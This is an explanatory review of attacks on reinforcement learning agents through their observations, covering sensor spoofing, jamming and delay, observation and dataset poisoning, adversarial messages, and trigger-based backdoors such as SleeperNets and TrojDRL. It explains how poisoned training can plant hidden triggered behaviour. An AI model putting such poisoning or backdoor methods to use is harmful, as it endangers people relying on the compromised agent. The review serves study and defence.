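# Sensing attacks on reinforcement learning in training and testing

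## What is a sensing attack, and when can it happen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, receives a number that rates the outcome, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. Engineers have applied the method to board games, robots, data centre cooling and self-driving cars. In each case, the agent gets information about the world only through its observations, such as camera images, position fixes or joint angles. A sensing attack deliberately falsifies, delays or blocks those observations before they reach the agent or the people who evaluate it.

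### The learning loop

In a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) explain the process with a self-driving car, an example that also illustrates most of the terms. Suppose the car is following a lorry. The state is the actual situation, including the gap to the lorry, both vehicles' speeds and the wet road. The observation is the car's sensor readings of that state. The agent uses it to choose an action, such as braking. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, such as +1 for each second of steady progress and −100 for a collision. The policy, written π, is the learned rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every observation.

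The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The basic model assumes that the agent observes the true state, but a sensing attack makes the observation differ from it.

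An agent that cared only about the next reward would accelerate towards the lorry, so the quantity to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps ahead counts as about −35 now. The value function V^π(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is its expected return from s if it first takes action a and then follows π. *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), an early survey of the security of these systems, gives the definitions in this form.

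A simple algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with one row per state and one column per action. After every step it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The sensor reading for s selects the entry to correct, and the reading for s′ determines the estimate of future reward. If the sensors report that a close lorry is distant and the agent accelerates, it records the result in the row for distant lorries and leaves the row for close ones unchanged.

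Tables work only for small problems. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, and no table has that many rows. A function approximator, usually a neural network, replaces the table with a formula with adjustable weights that produces a value or an action for any input. What the agent learns from one image then carries over to similar images. This also helps an attacker, because a correction based on a false observation also changes the outputs for observations that nobody falsified. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can also make a neural network err, a weakness that *Admissable* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) traces back to work on image classification.

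### Training, testing and deployment

*Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021) divides the life of a policy into three phases. During training, the agent gathers data from the environment or a simulator and improves its policy. During testing, developers measure how well the policy performs. If the result satisfies them, they put the policy to use in the execution phase, which most engineers call deployment.

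Designers of ordinary control systems have long studied sensor attacks that disturb a controller while it is running. Huang and colleagues argue that attacks on a learning agent can happen in any phase and do different harm in each. False observations in training can lead the agent to learn a bad policy and later behave dangerously. In testing, they can make the evaluation of its performance wrong. In deployment, any late, inaccurate or missing observation can make the system malfunction immediately.

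An attacker who interferes during training can stop once the agent has learned the wrong thing, but one who interferes during deployment has to continue because the policy itself remains intact. An attack during testing also leaves the policy unchanged, and does harm by leading developers to release a policy they would otherwise have held back. Huang and colleagues make this claim about testing in a single sentence, with no experiment or citation, so their review supports it only as a plausible possibility. The phases also overlap in practice. If an agent keeps learning after its release, the same false reading can cause both an immediate error and a lasting change in its policy.

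Much of the literature does not treat testing as a separate phase. Behzadan and Munir divide attacks into "training-time" and "test-time", using "test-time" for attacks on a finished policy in use. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) likewise distinguishes attacks during training from attacks at "inference time". A reader who takes "test time" to mean evaluation before release will greatly overestimate how much evidence exists about that phase.

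Falsified observations have received more study than blocked ones. In 2021, Huang and colleagues wrote that very few works had examined reinforcement learning with missing or inaccurate observations from a security perspective, and that both the attack models and the defences for spoofing and denial of service (making a signal unavailable) remained open problems. This overstated the gap for falsified observations. Three years earlier, Behzadan and Munir had listed five papers on altering what a policy observes after training, and two on doing so during training. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, treated the manipulation of observations as an established category with its own formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The claim was more accurate for blocked observations. In September 2026, Stahlhofen and colleagues still described the case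 of an attacker who chooses which readings go missing as "mostly unexplored".

### Spoofing, jamming and delay

Spoofing gives the agent a false reading in place of the true one. Huang and colleagues describe it with a map K. For each true state s, K supplies a probability distribution over all the states that the agent might observe instead, so that K(o | s) is the probability that the agent observes o when the truth is s. An invented example for the car, with only three states, looks like this:

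| True state | Observed: lorry near | Observed: lorry far | Observed: no lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry near | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Lorry far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No lorry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row sums to 1. An accurate, untampered sensor would have 1 in every cell where the observation matches the truth. In this example, the attacker leaves two rows unchanged and hides a close lorry four times out of five. Models of unreliable sensors use the same mathematics, but their numbers reflect chance or wear rather than the choices of an attacker who wants to do harm.

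K depends only on the present state, so it cannot describe an attacker who replays an old reading or waits for a particular moment. It also cannot represent a missing reading, because it always returns a state.

Jamming produces silence. Stahlhofen and colleagues model it by letting the attacker choose a set u of at most k readings to remove. The agent then observes

m_u(s)_i = ⊥ if i is in u, and s_i otherwise,

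where s_i is the i-th reading and ⊥ stands for "missing". In their model the attacker picks u once and keeps to it, which suits a destroyed sensor better than interference that comes and goes. They doubt that a hacker who shifts every sensor value on a robot by a tiny amount, the usual assumption in this field, is a likelier threat than one who disables the few sensors on which the robot relies most.

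The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction for pilots between jamming, which blocks a signal, and spoofing, which sends false information to the receiver. In the July 2026 revision of its bulletin on satellite navigation, EASA notes that crews typically notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving signals, although no specific alert identifies the kind of interference. How easily a learning agent can notice a missing reading depends on how engineers encode it. If a lost distance reading arrives as zero, the agent cannot tell it from a real reading from a lorry at the bumper. Stahlhofen and colleagues fill gaps with zeros but add a list of flags that marks which readings are missing.

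Both kinds of interference are common outside the laboratory. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026), published by CNN, reports that interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward. Some ships' systems placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. A second firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, gave a lower figure, 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* describes the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles. The salvage took more than five weeks. These incidents are good evidence that attackers can falsify positions on a large scale, but they don't show how a learning agent would respond, because human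 crews were navigating the ships.

Attackers can also combine the two techniques. Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* (2026) that strong jamming first makes a receiver lose the real satellite signals. The receiver then searches for anything similar and locks onto a false signal that is stronger than the noise.

Attackers can interfere with cameras in a similar way. Huang and colleagues give the example of lasers that blind a self-driving car's cameras one after another until the car crashes. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, a laboratory study from the University of Twente, used commodity hardware to demonstrate blinding, jamming, spoofing and replay attacks on a camera system and on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A replay attack feeds a sensor a recording of an earlier signal.

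A delay makes correct readings arrive late. A car that receives its position one second late steers according to where it was a second ago. If the delay is a fixed number of steps d, the agent can in principle compensate by treating the last known state and the d actions taken since as one enlarged state. Huang and colleagues point out that the number of enlarged states grows exponentially with d. With three possible actions and a delay of ten steps, each original state becomes 59,049 enlarged states. Agents that learn from a stored batch of data tolerate some delay because they start learning only after the data have arrived, but agents that learn as they act are more sensitive to it.

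### Attacks on rewards, actuators and the environment

Observations are one of several signals that pass between an agent and its surroundings. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a set of tutorial slides, sets out a single protocol in which an attacker can alter the state that the agent perceives, the reward it receives or the action that the environment carries out. An attacker can also change the environment itself. In the car, the possibilities differ as follows:

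| Target | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The observation, while the road stays as it is | A lorry 10 metres ahead appears to be 60 metres away |
| Reward | The number that rates an outcome | Safe driving earns −1 in place of +1 |
| Actuator | The action, after the agent has chosen it | The agent chooses to brake and the car turns right |
| Environment dynamics | The world, and with it the transition probabilities | Someone rearranges obstacles on the road |

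If an attacker moves real obstacles, the sensors still report the altered road accurately, so this is an environment attack rather than a sensing attack. Not all authors follow this distinction. Lei and colleagues class a falsely inserted car as an "environmental" attack even when it changes only what the agent perceives.

Real attacks tend to affect more than one of these channels, partly because one sensor can feed several signals. Behzadan and Munir describe a car whose reward depends on its distance from the destination as measured by GPS, so spoofing the GPS signal falsifies both the position and the reward. Actuator attacks also falsify the data the agent learns from, because the agent stores the action it chose with the result of a different one. Attackers may also combine channels on purpose. To plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, they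 usually alter observations and rewards together.

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) show in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* that an attacker who changes only the observations during training can make the agent learn false dynamics. Their attacker picks a random permutation of the states and uses it to relabel every observation, without needing to know the transition probabilities. Each permutation is an instance of K with a single 1 in every row. If the permutation swaps "near" and "far", the agent learns to brake when it observes "far", because in training that label meant a close lorry. Once the attack stops, the agent brakes for distant lorries and keeps its speed behind close ones. Had the swap continued, the agent would have driven well with the same policy. The danger in this example comes from the change between phases, so a test conducted under the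 swapped labels would not reveal it.

### What a threat model has to specify

A claim that an attack succeeds or a defence works means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much, and what they are trying to achieve.

Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the details of the agent's network and algorithm, to black-box, where the attacker lacks them. Behzadan and Munir separate this from knowledge of the environment, since someone may understand a game perfectly and know nothing of the agent that plays it. Knowledge is also distinct from access. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who knows very little, having only recordings of safe runs of the task, possibly by a different controller. Yet at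 every control step this attacker reads the current observation o_t and delivers an altered one:

o_t^adv = o_t + δ_t, with no component of δ_t larger than ε in size.

The agent chooses its action from the altered observation, and the physical state then changes according to its usual dynamics. An intruder who can read and rewrite a robot's sensor stream in real time has considerable power, even without access to the weights of the robot's network.

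The bound ε is the attacker's budget, which different studies measure in units that can't be converted into one another. Stahlhofen and colleagues count missing readings. Behzadan and Munir mention limits on the pixels changed in each frame and on how often the attacker may change a frame. Lu and colleagues cap the average cost of replacing the true dynamics with false ones. Rathbun and colleagues limit the share of training observations that the attacker may poison, and report successful attacks at rates below 0.05%. This rate measures only how many steps the attacker touches. The attacker has already broken into the computer on which the agent trains, and can also rewrite the rewards at those steps.

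A targeted attacker wants the agent to adopt a particular policy or action, while an untargeted attacker only wants it to perform badly. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* treats an untargeted attack as a targeted one in which the target is any policy with a value below some threshold c. The slides also distinguish attackers who follow a fixed plan from those who adapt to what the agent has learned. In one example with falsified rewards, the number of rounds an adaptive attacker needs grows polynomially with the number of states, while a fixed plan can need exponentially many. However, the adaptive attacker must see the agent's table of action values in every round, and its changing interference may be easier to detect.

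The timing of access within training also matters. With what Rathbun and colleagues call inner-loop access, the attacker changes data during an episode (one complete run of the task). At each step the attacker sees the state before the agent does and must decide at once whether to alter it, without knowing how the episode will end. With outer-loop access, the attacker waits until the episode is over, looks through the full record of observations, actions and rewards, and alters parts of it before the agent learns from it. The agent has then acted on true observations, and only its record of them is false.

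Rathbun and colleagues argue that outer-loop attacks require no more access than inner-loop ones and let the attacker see more. This is true for an intruder inside the training computer, which is the case they assume, but not for someone with a laser or a radio transmitter, who can falsify a reading only when the sensor takes it and never sees the stored record.

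## Can false observations alone teach a dangerous policy?

Someone with a laser or a radio transmitter can change what a learning agent observes, but usually can't change its rewards. This limits the attack because, as long as the rewards stay accurate, the agent loses points for every crash in training, whatever it observes. However, a false observation can make the agent associate a crash with the wrong sensor reading and learn to avoid the wrong situation. Whether this produces a dangerous policy depends on how consistently the attacker falsifies the readings.

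### A road that is clear or blocked

In each episode, a car chooses once whether to go or brake on a road that is equally likely to be clear or blocked. Going earns +1 if the road is clear and −10 if it is blocked, and braking always earns 0. In training, the sensor reports the wrong state with probability f, but the rewards are always accurate. The agent tries both actions often enough to learn each one's average reward for each sensor reading.

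Because the two states are equally likely and the sensor errs equally often in both, any given reading is false with probability f. When the sensor reports "clear", the road is therefore clear with probability 1 − f and blocked with probability f:

value of going on "clear" = (1 − f)(+1) + f(−10) = 1 − 11f

This is positive only if f is below 1/11. When the sensor reports "blocked", the probabilities swap:

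value of going on "blocked" = f(+1) + (1 − f)(−10) = 11f − 10

Going on "blocked" has a positive value only if f is above 10/11. Braking is worth 0, so the agent goes whenever going has a positive value. If f is below 1/11, the agent learns the correct rule. If f is between 1/11 and 10/11, it always brakes. If f is above 10/11, it learns the inverted rule, braking on "clear" and going on "blocked".

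| Share of false readings, f | Rule learned | Average return in training | Average return with honest sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | Correct | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Always brake | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Inverted | 0.225 | −5 |
| 1 | Inverted | 0.5 | −5 |

At f = 1, the agent earns 0.5 in training, the same as an agent with an accurate sensor, because it learns a policy that suits the sensor it has. If the attack then stops and the sensor becomes accurate, the car brakes on clear roads for a reward of 0 and drives into every obstruction for −10, which averages −5. Developers who look only at the training return can't tell the two agents apart. This is the two-state version of the permutation attack by Lu, Lai and Xu.

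Random noise instead pushes f towards one half, where the readings contain no information and the best policy is to brake every time. A car that always brakes is useless but does no harm. The car learns the dangerous, inverted rule only if the sensor is wrong more than ten times in eleven. Consistent falsification or a sensor wired backwards can cause this, but random noise is very unlikely to.

If going earns a reward of g on a clear road and a penalty of L on a blocked one, the thresholds are g/(g + L) and L/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 100, the agent always brakes once 1 reading in 101 is false, and the attacker has to falsify more than 100 in 101 to invert the rule. When g and L are equal, both thresholds are one half and the harmless middle range disappears.

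The effect also depends on which readings the attacker falsifies. Suppose the attacker only hides obstructions, reporting a blocked road as "clear" with probability f. Going on "clear" then has an expected reward of (1 − 10f)/(1 + f), while going on "blocked" still gives −10 every time. Once f exceeds 1/10, the expected reward for going on "clear" is negative and the agent becomes too cautious. To teach it to drive at obstructions, the attacker must also report clear roads as blocked. If f is 1, the agent never encounters the reading "blocked" in training, so its later response to that reading depends on the initial values in its table.

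Noise looks less dangerous in this example than it might elsewhere, because braking is safe in both states. A car on a motorway or a drone in flight may have no action that is always safe, so an agent made useless by noise could still cause an accident.

### How much an attacker has to falsify

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied falsified rewards using an agent that learns by table-based Q-learning to minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They concentrate on attackers who always give the same false cost for the same state and action. They show that if the false costs are also bounded, the agent's values converge, but to the wrong numbers. As in the road example, the agent can learn something definite from false data because the data are consistent.

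In a later review, Huang and colleagues restate the main limit as follows, with c for the true costs, c̃ for the false ones, and Q* and Q̃* for the action values that the agent learns from each:

‖Q̃* − Q*‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − γ)

The double bars measure the size of a difference, for instance by its largest single entry. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an attacker who changes no cost by more than 0.1 can't move any action value by more than 1. The same inequality implies that, to impose a chosen policy, an attacker must falsify the costs by at least (1 − γ) times the distance from Q* to the nearest action values under which that policy is best. This holds however much the attacker knows. Huang and Zhu show that falsifying costs in a small subset of states can be enough.

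In the road example γ is effectively 0, because there is only one decision. On a blocked road, going is worth −10 and braking 0. An attacker who can falsify only the rewards has to close this gap of 10, and the smallest change that does so raises the reward for going by 5 and lowers the reward for braking by 5. If this attacker changes each reward by less than 5, the agent still brakes. An attacker who inverts the sensor can make the agent drive at an obstruction without changing any reward.

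A similar limit applies to false readings when the agent makes a single decision. For each reading, the agent learns the average reward over the states that produced it. If at most a share f of those cases are false, and the rewards for an action span a range W, the learned value can differ from the true value by at most fW. Here W is 11, and the learned value of going when the reading is "blocked" has to rise by 10 before the agent's choice changes. So f must be at least 10/11, which agrees with the threshold above.

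This limit is much less useful in practice than the one for costs. It depends only on how often readings are false, so a distance wrong by a centimetre counts the same as one wrong by a kilometre. If an attacker slightly changes every camera image, f is 1 and the limit rules nothing out. Over several steps, false readings also distort the agent's estimate of future rewards. Like the limit for costs, this limit assumes that the agent stores its values in a table.

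### Messages added to a true observation

If f is 0, a table-based agent in the one-step example learns exactly what it should. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) examined whether the same is true of neural networks. Their attacker can only append a message to the true observation, and can't alter, hide or delay any part of it. Economists use "cheap talk" for communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

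In this model, the message m(s) depends only on the current state s, and the agent observes the pair (s, m(s)), so strictly speaking nothing it observes is false. The message affects neither the rewards nor the next state. The rule that generates it is deterministic, stays fixed for a whole training run and does not depend on the agent's actions or weights. Lu and colleagues give the example of an interactive billboard in the background of a self-driving car's training images.

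They prove two propositions about how little such an attacker can do. In the first, the agent keeps a table with a row for every pair of state and message. If the starting values don't depend on the message, the attacker cannot influence what the agent learns. Suppose one attacker shows a red billboard on clear roads and another shows a blue one. One agent updates the row for (clear, red) and the other updates the row for (clear, blue). Both rows start equal, and the colour changes neither the reward nor what happens next, so the two agents make identical updates throughout.

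This proof covers only the pairs that occur in training. If the attacker changes the billboard after training, the agent looks up a row it has never updated and acts on the starting values there. The attacker can then make the agent behave as if it were untrained, but can't choose its actions.

The second proposition covers any learner with a guarantee of reaching an optimal policy in every Markov decision process. A process with messages is just another Markov decision process with more states, so the guarantee still applies. Because the messages don't affect rewards or transitions, the best possible return is also the same as before:

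Q(s, a) = Q̄(s, m(s), a)

where Q̄ is the optimal action value with messages and Q the one without them. The attacker can still slow the learner down, though, possibly by a great deal. The guarantee concerns the eventual result and offers little comfort to developers who stop training after a fixed number of steps.

Neural networks lack this protection because they don't store a separate entry for each observation. The effect is easiest to see in the simplest function approximator, a weighted sum of the numbers in the observation. When the agent corrects its output for one observation, its output for another changes in proportion to their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose the agent represents a clear road as (1, 0) and a blocked one as (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so learning about one doesn't change the agent's output for the other, just as in a table.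 If the attacker appends a 3 to both, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is now 9, and the dot product of each with itself is 10. A crash that lowers the estimated value of going on a blocked road by 10 points therefore also lowers it by 9 on a clear road. Weights that give the right answer for both roads still exist, but while the agent is learning them, its corrections for one road partly undo its corrections for the other.

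A neural network shares its weights between observations in a more complicated way, so it is hard to work out by hand which messages would do the most damage. Lu and colleagues found them by repeated trials. In each round they tried many slightly different message rules, trained new agents from scratch under them, and shifted the attacker towards the rules that did the most harm. In the Cartpole task, they trained more than eight million agents in two hours on four graphics processors. The attacker never needs access to the real agent's weights, but it needs a copy of the task and a similar learner to practise on. This is practical for a toy problem, but someone renting a billboard could not come close to affording millions of complete training runs for a commercial driving system.

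They used four simulated tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the message | Phases attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 2 | Training and deployment |
| Pendulum | Swing a pendulum upright and hold it there | 3 | 2 | Training and deployment |
| Reacher | Move a jointed arm to a target | 10 | 4 | Training and deployment |
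| Breakout (a simplified version) | Break bricks with a bouncing ball | 400 | 32 | Training only |

The training experiments compared the attacker with a message rule fixed at random, a rule that sent only zeros, and an "ally" optimised to help the agent. Agents that trained with the attacker's messages earned far less reward than agents that received random messages or zeros. Agents with an ally learned faster. Random messages seemed to improve learning in Pendulum, so extra inputs are not harmful in themselves. The results are training curves averaged over ten agents, all facing the same trained attacker. This is good evidence that a successful attacker also works on new agents, but it doesn't show how reliably the search produces one.

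Lu and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of interference in Cartpole. They divided the agents' experience into ten segments, from early to late in the episode, and compared the updates that each segment would cause. Updates from the early and late segments conflicted when the attacker sent the messages and reinforced each other when the ally did.

Lu and colleagues also tested an attacker that learned at the same time as the agent. It could randomise its messages, change them during training and practise directly on the agent, but it did less harm, and the agent eventually learned to ignore it. They attribute this to the attacker's failure to account for how the agent's policy would develop over the whole of training.

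An agent that performs badly in training poses little danger, because its developers will notice and keep working on it. The experiments on deployment are more worrying. The agent first trained on its normal task while receiving one set of messages. After training, the attacker used a second message rule to try to steer the agent towards a different goal. In Reacher, the agent had learned to move the arm to a blue circle, and the attacker wanted it to reach a yellow one. In Cartpole the attacker's goal was a point on the track, and in Pendulum it was an angle. The attacker had only one attempt at each agent, with no earlier trials of the second rule on it.

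Lu and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training an ordinary agent to pursue the attacker's goal directly, with full control of the arm, cart or pendulum. The manipulated agents did almost as well. To test whether the messages during training had mattered, they replaced them with random ones and let the second attacker practise on the finished agent. Even with this practice, the attacker could not reach the maximum in Reacher. In Pendulum, ten agents trained with the attacker's messages responded to later messages over a much wider range and much more uniformly than ten trained with random ones, which explains how an attacker could steer an agent it had never encountered.

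The car with the inverted sensor becomes dangerous when the attacker leaves, whereas the agent in Reacher follows the attacker only while someone is still sending it messages in deployment.

Lu and colleagues argue that many real observations already contain irrelevant parts that outsiders can influence, so the attack does not require an appended channel, which few engineers would add. Cartpole agents need only two of their four readings, and when the attacker altered only the other two, the effect was similar to that of appended messages. When the attacker could alter all four, it could make different states look alike, and the damage was far greater.

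### Altered frames and altered records

Several years earlier, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had tried this stronger form of attack, in which the attacker changes the true observation. They use "policy induction" to mean making an agent adopt a policy the attacker chooses. They attacked a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, as it learned to play the video game Pong from the screen. The attacker could slightly change any pixel in a frame before the agent received it, but could not change the score, which served as the reward.

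Changes to the pixels can still corrupt what the agent learns, even when the score is true, because each Q-learning update also uses the network's own estimate of future rewards, which it calculates from the next frame. If an altered frame makes the network overrate a bad move, the agent carries that error into its estimate for the previous move. This can't happen in the one-step road example, which has no next frame.

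Behzadan and Munir first trained an agent to lose at Pong by rewarding it for every point it conceded. The attacker could not inspect the target network, so it trained a replica on the same observations and calculated pixel changes that made the replica prefer the losing agent's move. The attack relies on different networks making similar mistakes. In a separate test, more than 70% of the changes designed for one network also affected a second network trained on the same experience.

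*Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017) reports that an attacked agent's reward fell below that of an unattacked agent after only 12 epochs (rounds of training), and that the attacked agent kept losing for the rest of the experiment. However, the attacker was still altering frames during these losses. The agent may have learned a losing policy, or it may have learned a reasonable one and chosen badly because the frames it saw were false. A test on clean frames would have shown which, but Behzadan and Munir don't report one. Their experiment shows that altered frames can ruin an agent's play during training, but it is weaker evidence that they can teach it a bad policy that persists.

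In *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) gave the attacker outer-loop access, meaning that it altered the states, actions or rewards in the agent's record only after the agent had acted on true observations. The agent's score therefore reflects what it has learned, rather than the effect of false observations while it acts. Sun and colleagues call the whole record the "observation", but only an attack on the recorded states counts as false observation in the usual sense.

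The attack mainly targeted policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing the action with the highest estimated value. The attacker knows nothing about the environment beyond what is in the records. It must know the agent's learning algorithm, and the attack works better if the attacker can also read the agent's weights. The attacker can corrupt only a limited number of updates and can change each record only by a limited amount.

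The attacker therefore has to choose which updates to interfere with. Before each update, it simulates the result with and without its changes, and it interferes when they would shift the policy most. It also keeps its own estimate of returns based on the true records. The agent can't do the same once its records are false, so the attacker can judge the agent's performance more accurately than the agent can.

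Sun and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on five simulated tasks, ranging from Cartpole to a running robot, and averaged the results over ten runs. The attack lowered rewards more than randomly corrupting the rewards did, and in almost every case it also did better than a version that chose its moments at random. Random corruption often achieved little and sometimes even helped the agent, so it was a poor way to produce a particular bad policy, as in the road example.

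Another experiment tested whether an attack could teach a specific policy, "always move right", in Cartpole and in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. The attack succeeded whether it altered states, actions or rewards. The version that altered only states is the most direct evidence from these experiments that false observations alone can teach an attacker's policy, because the agent's rewards and recorded actions remained true. But the policy is crude. An agent that always moves right soon drops the pole, and its developers would notice. The result also depends on outer-loop access, which someone with only a laser lacks.

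Sun and colleagues also adapted the method of Behzadan and Munir to policy-gradient agents, but it mostly failed, even with much larger changes. A deep Q-network normally takes the action with the highest value, so an attacker only has to raise the target action's value slightly above the others. A policy-gradient agent assigns each action a probability and chooses at random according to those probabilities, so if the attacker raises the target action's probability to 51%, the agent still does something else 49% of the time.

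The same paper contains a partial counterpart to the limit for falsified costs. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest change to the record that would shift the policy by more than δ in at least one state. If the attacker stays within that radius, the loss of expected return from the update is at most

4δ²γA / (1 − γ)² + 2δ Σ g(s) max |A(s, a)|

Here A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. A is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and g(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s. The sum is over all states, and the maximum is over the actions in each state.

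Sun and colleagues mention only the first term in their main text, which makes the loss look negligible when δ is small, but the proof in their appendix includes both terms. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, the total is at most (39,600δ² + 200δ) times A, and the second term is larger when δ is below about 0.005.

This limit starts from how far the policy has moved. For costs, engineers can calculate a size below which any falsification is harmless. To do the same for observations, they would first need the stability radius, which depends on the algorithm, the current policy and the data in that update. The attacker estimates the effect of a change by simulating the update each time. The result therefore does not show, for example, that position errors of less than two metres in training are safe.

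### Copying an expert from altered images

In all of these attacks on observations, the agent could still learn from true rewards, which limited what the attacker could teach it. Behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, lacks this safeguard because it uses no rewards or trial and error. A network learns from recorded demonstrations to predict which action an expert took in each situation.

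In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked behavioral cloning in a simulated car racing game. The expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. They added a patch of 3 by 3 pixels to the top left corner of some images in which the expert accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every action in the data is one the expert took. The network learns to associate the patch with acceleration because the patch appears only with that action in the training data.

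With a patch on 5% of the acceleration images, which amounted to 2.31% of the whole dataset, Kalra and colleagues obtained these averages over ten training runs:

| Patch | Mean reward in normal driving | How often the policy accelerated when the patch was present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841.28 | 30.80% |
| Red | 838.99 | 96.45% |
| Random-looking noise | 836.56 | 80.35% |

The poisoned policies drove almost as well as the clean one without a patch and accelerated nearly every time a red one was present. Normal driving began to suffer only when more than 70 to 80% of the acceleration images contained the patch, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training. A simpler explanation is that the training data no longer included any examples of the car accelerating without a patch.

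The harm the patch does depends on when it appears, because unwanted acceleration matters little on a straight road. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker to show the patch 100 times. When the red patch appeared at random moments, the mean reward fell only from 832.74 to 794.96. When it appeared only while the policy was almost certain of some action other than accelerating, as it might be in a sharp bend, the mean reward fell to −4,731.69. That mean has a standard error of 1,178.56 over 100 runs, so individual runs must have differed by thousands of points and the mean does not describe a typical one. With the noise patch, the same timing reduced the reward from 858.38 to 577.43. To time the attack this way, the attacker has to read the policy's action probabilities while it is driving.

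The result doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where an agent that accelerates at the wrong moment in training loses reward and can correct itself. The cheap-talk attacker gained comparable control over agents that received true rewards, but only on three small tasks and, in Cartpole, after millions of practice runs. Kalra and colleagues needed only write access to a folder of images. Attackers who want to control a reinforcement learning agent with similarly little effort usually falsify its rewards as well.

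## How does a policy come to misbehave only when a trigger appears?

An attacker who can falsify both observations and rewards can plant a backdoor in the agent. The agent does its task well until a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of a camera image, and then takes the attacker's target action. Because the agent learns from rewards, the attacker has to make the target action seem rewarding. Since 2019, researchers have found increasingly reliable ways to do this, mostly by assuming that the attacker controls the computer on which the agent trains.

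### Two aims that don't conflict

In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues define the attacker's aims as two optimisation problems. Here δ(s) is the observation s with the trigger added, a⁺ is the target action, π⁺ is the poisoned policy, and π is the policy that the same algorithm would have learned without the attack:

Attack success: maximise the average over s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

Stealth: minimise the average over s of | V^π⁺(s) − V^π(s) |

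The first average is the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. The second compares expected returns in the original task, without triggers, so the two policies don't have to behave alike. A car with a poisoned policy could brake later than one with a clean policy and still meet the condition if it earned the same return.

The first aim doesn't account for consequences, so accelerating on an empty road counts as much as accelerating towards a lorry. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third aim of reducing the agent's return as much as possible when the trigger is present. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) adds a control, in which an unpoisoned agent should perform equally well with and without the trigger. If it doesn't, the patch might confuse any network.

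An agent trained to maximise its return can learn to do something harmful on cue because the harmful and normal behaviours are responses to different observations. A table-based agent, for example, has one row for "lorry near" and another for "lorry near, with patch". If the attacker makes accelerating the most rewarding action in the second row and leaves the first row unchanged, the agent maximises its return by braking for ordinary lorries and accelerating towards lorries with a patch. An agent that learns better will acquire both habits more reliably.

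Cui and colleagues prove that a policy with both properties exists if triggered observations never occur in normal operation and each targeted state has a single best action. They also show that an attacker can alter the task so that this policy becomes optimal. The proof doesn't establish how much data the attacker must falsify for a neural network to learn that policy.

In practice, the two rows are not fully separate, because the estimate for a normal observation includes the value of the next one, which may contain the trigger. If the agent expects a bonus there, it overvalues the preceding normal state. The attacker has to make the bonus large enough to change the agent's behaviour in triggered states without distorting its behaviour elsewhere.

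### Fixed rewards in TrojDRL

Kiourti and colleagues describe TrojDRL as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. At regular intervals during training, the attacker adds a patch to the upper left corner of the latest video frame and replaces the reward with a fixed number:

R(δ(s), a) = +c if a = a⁺, and −c otherwise

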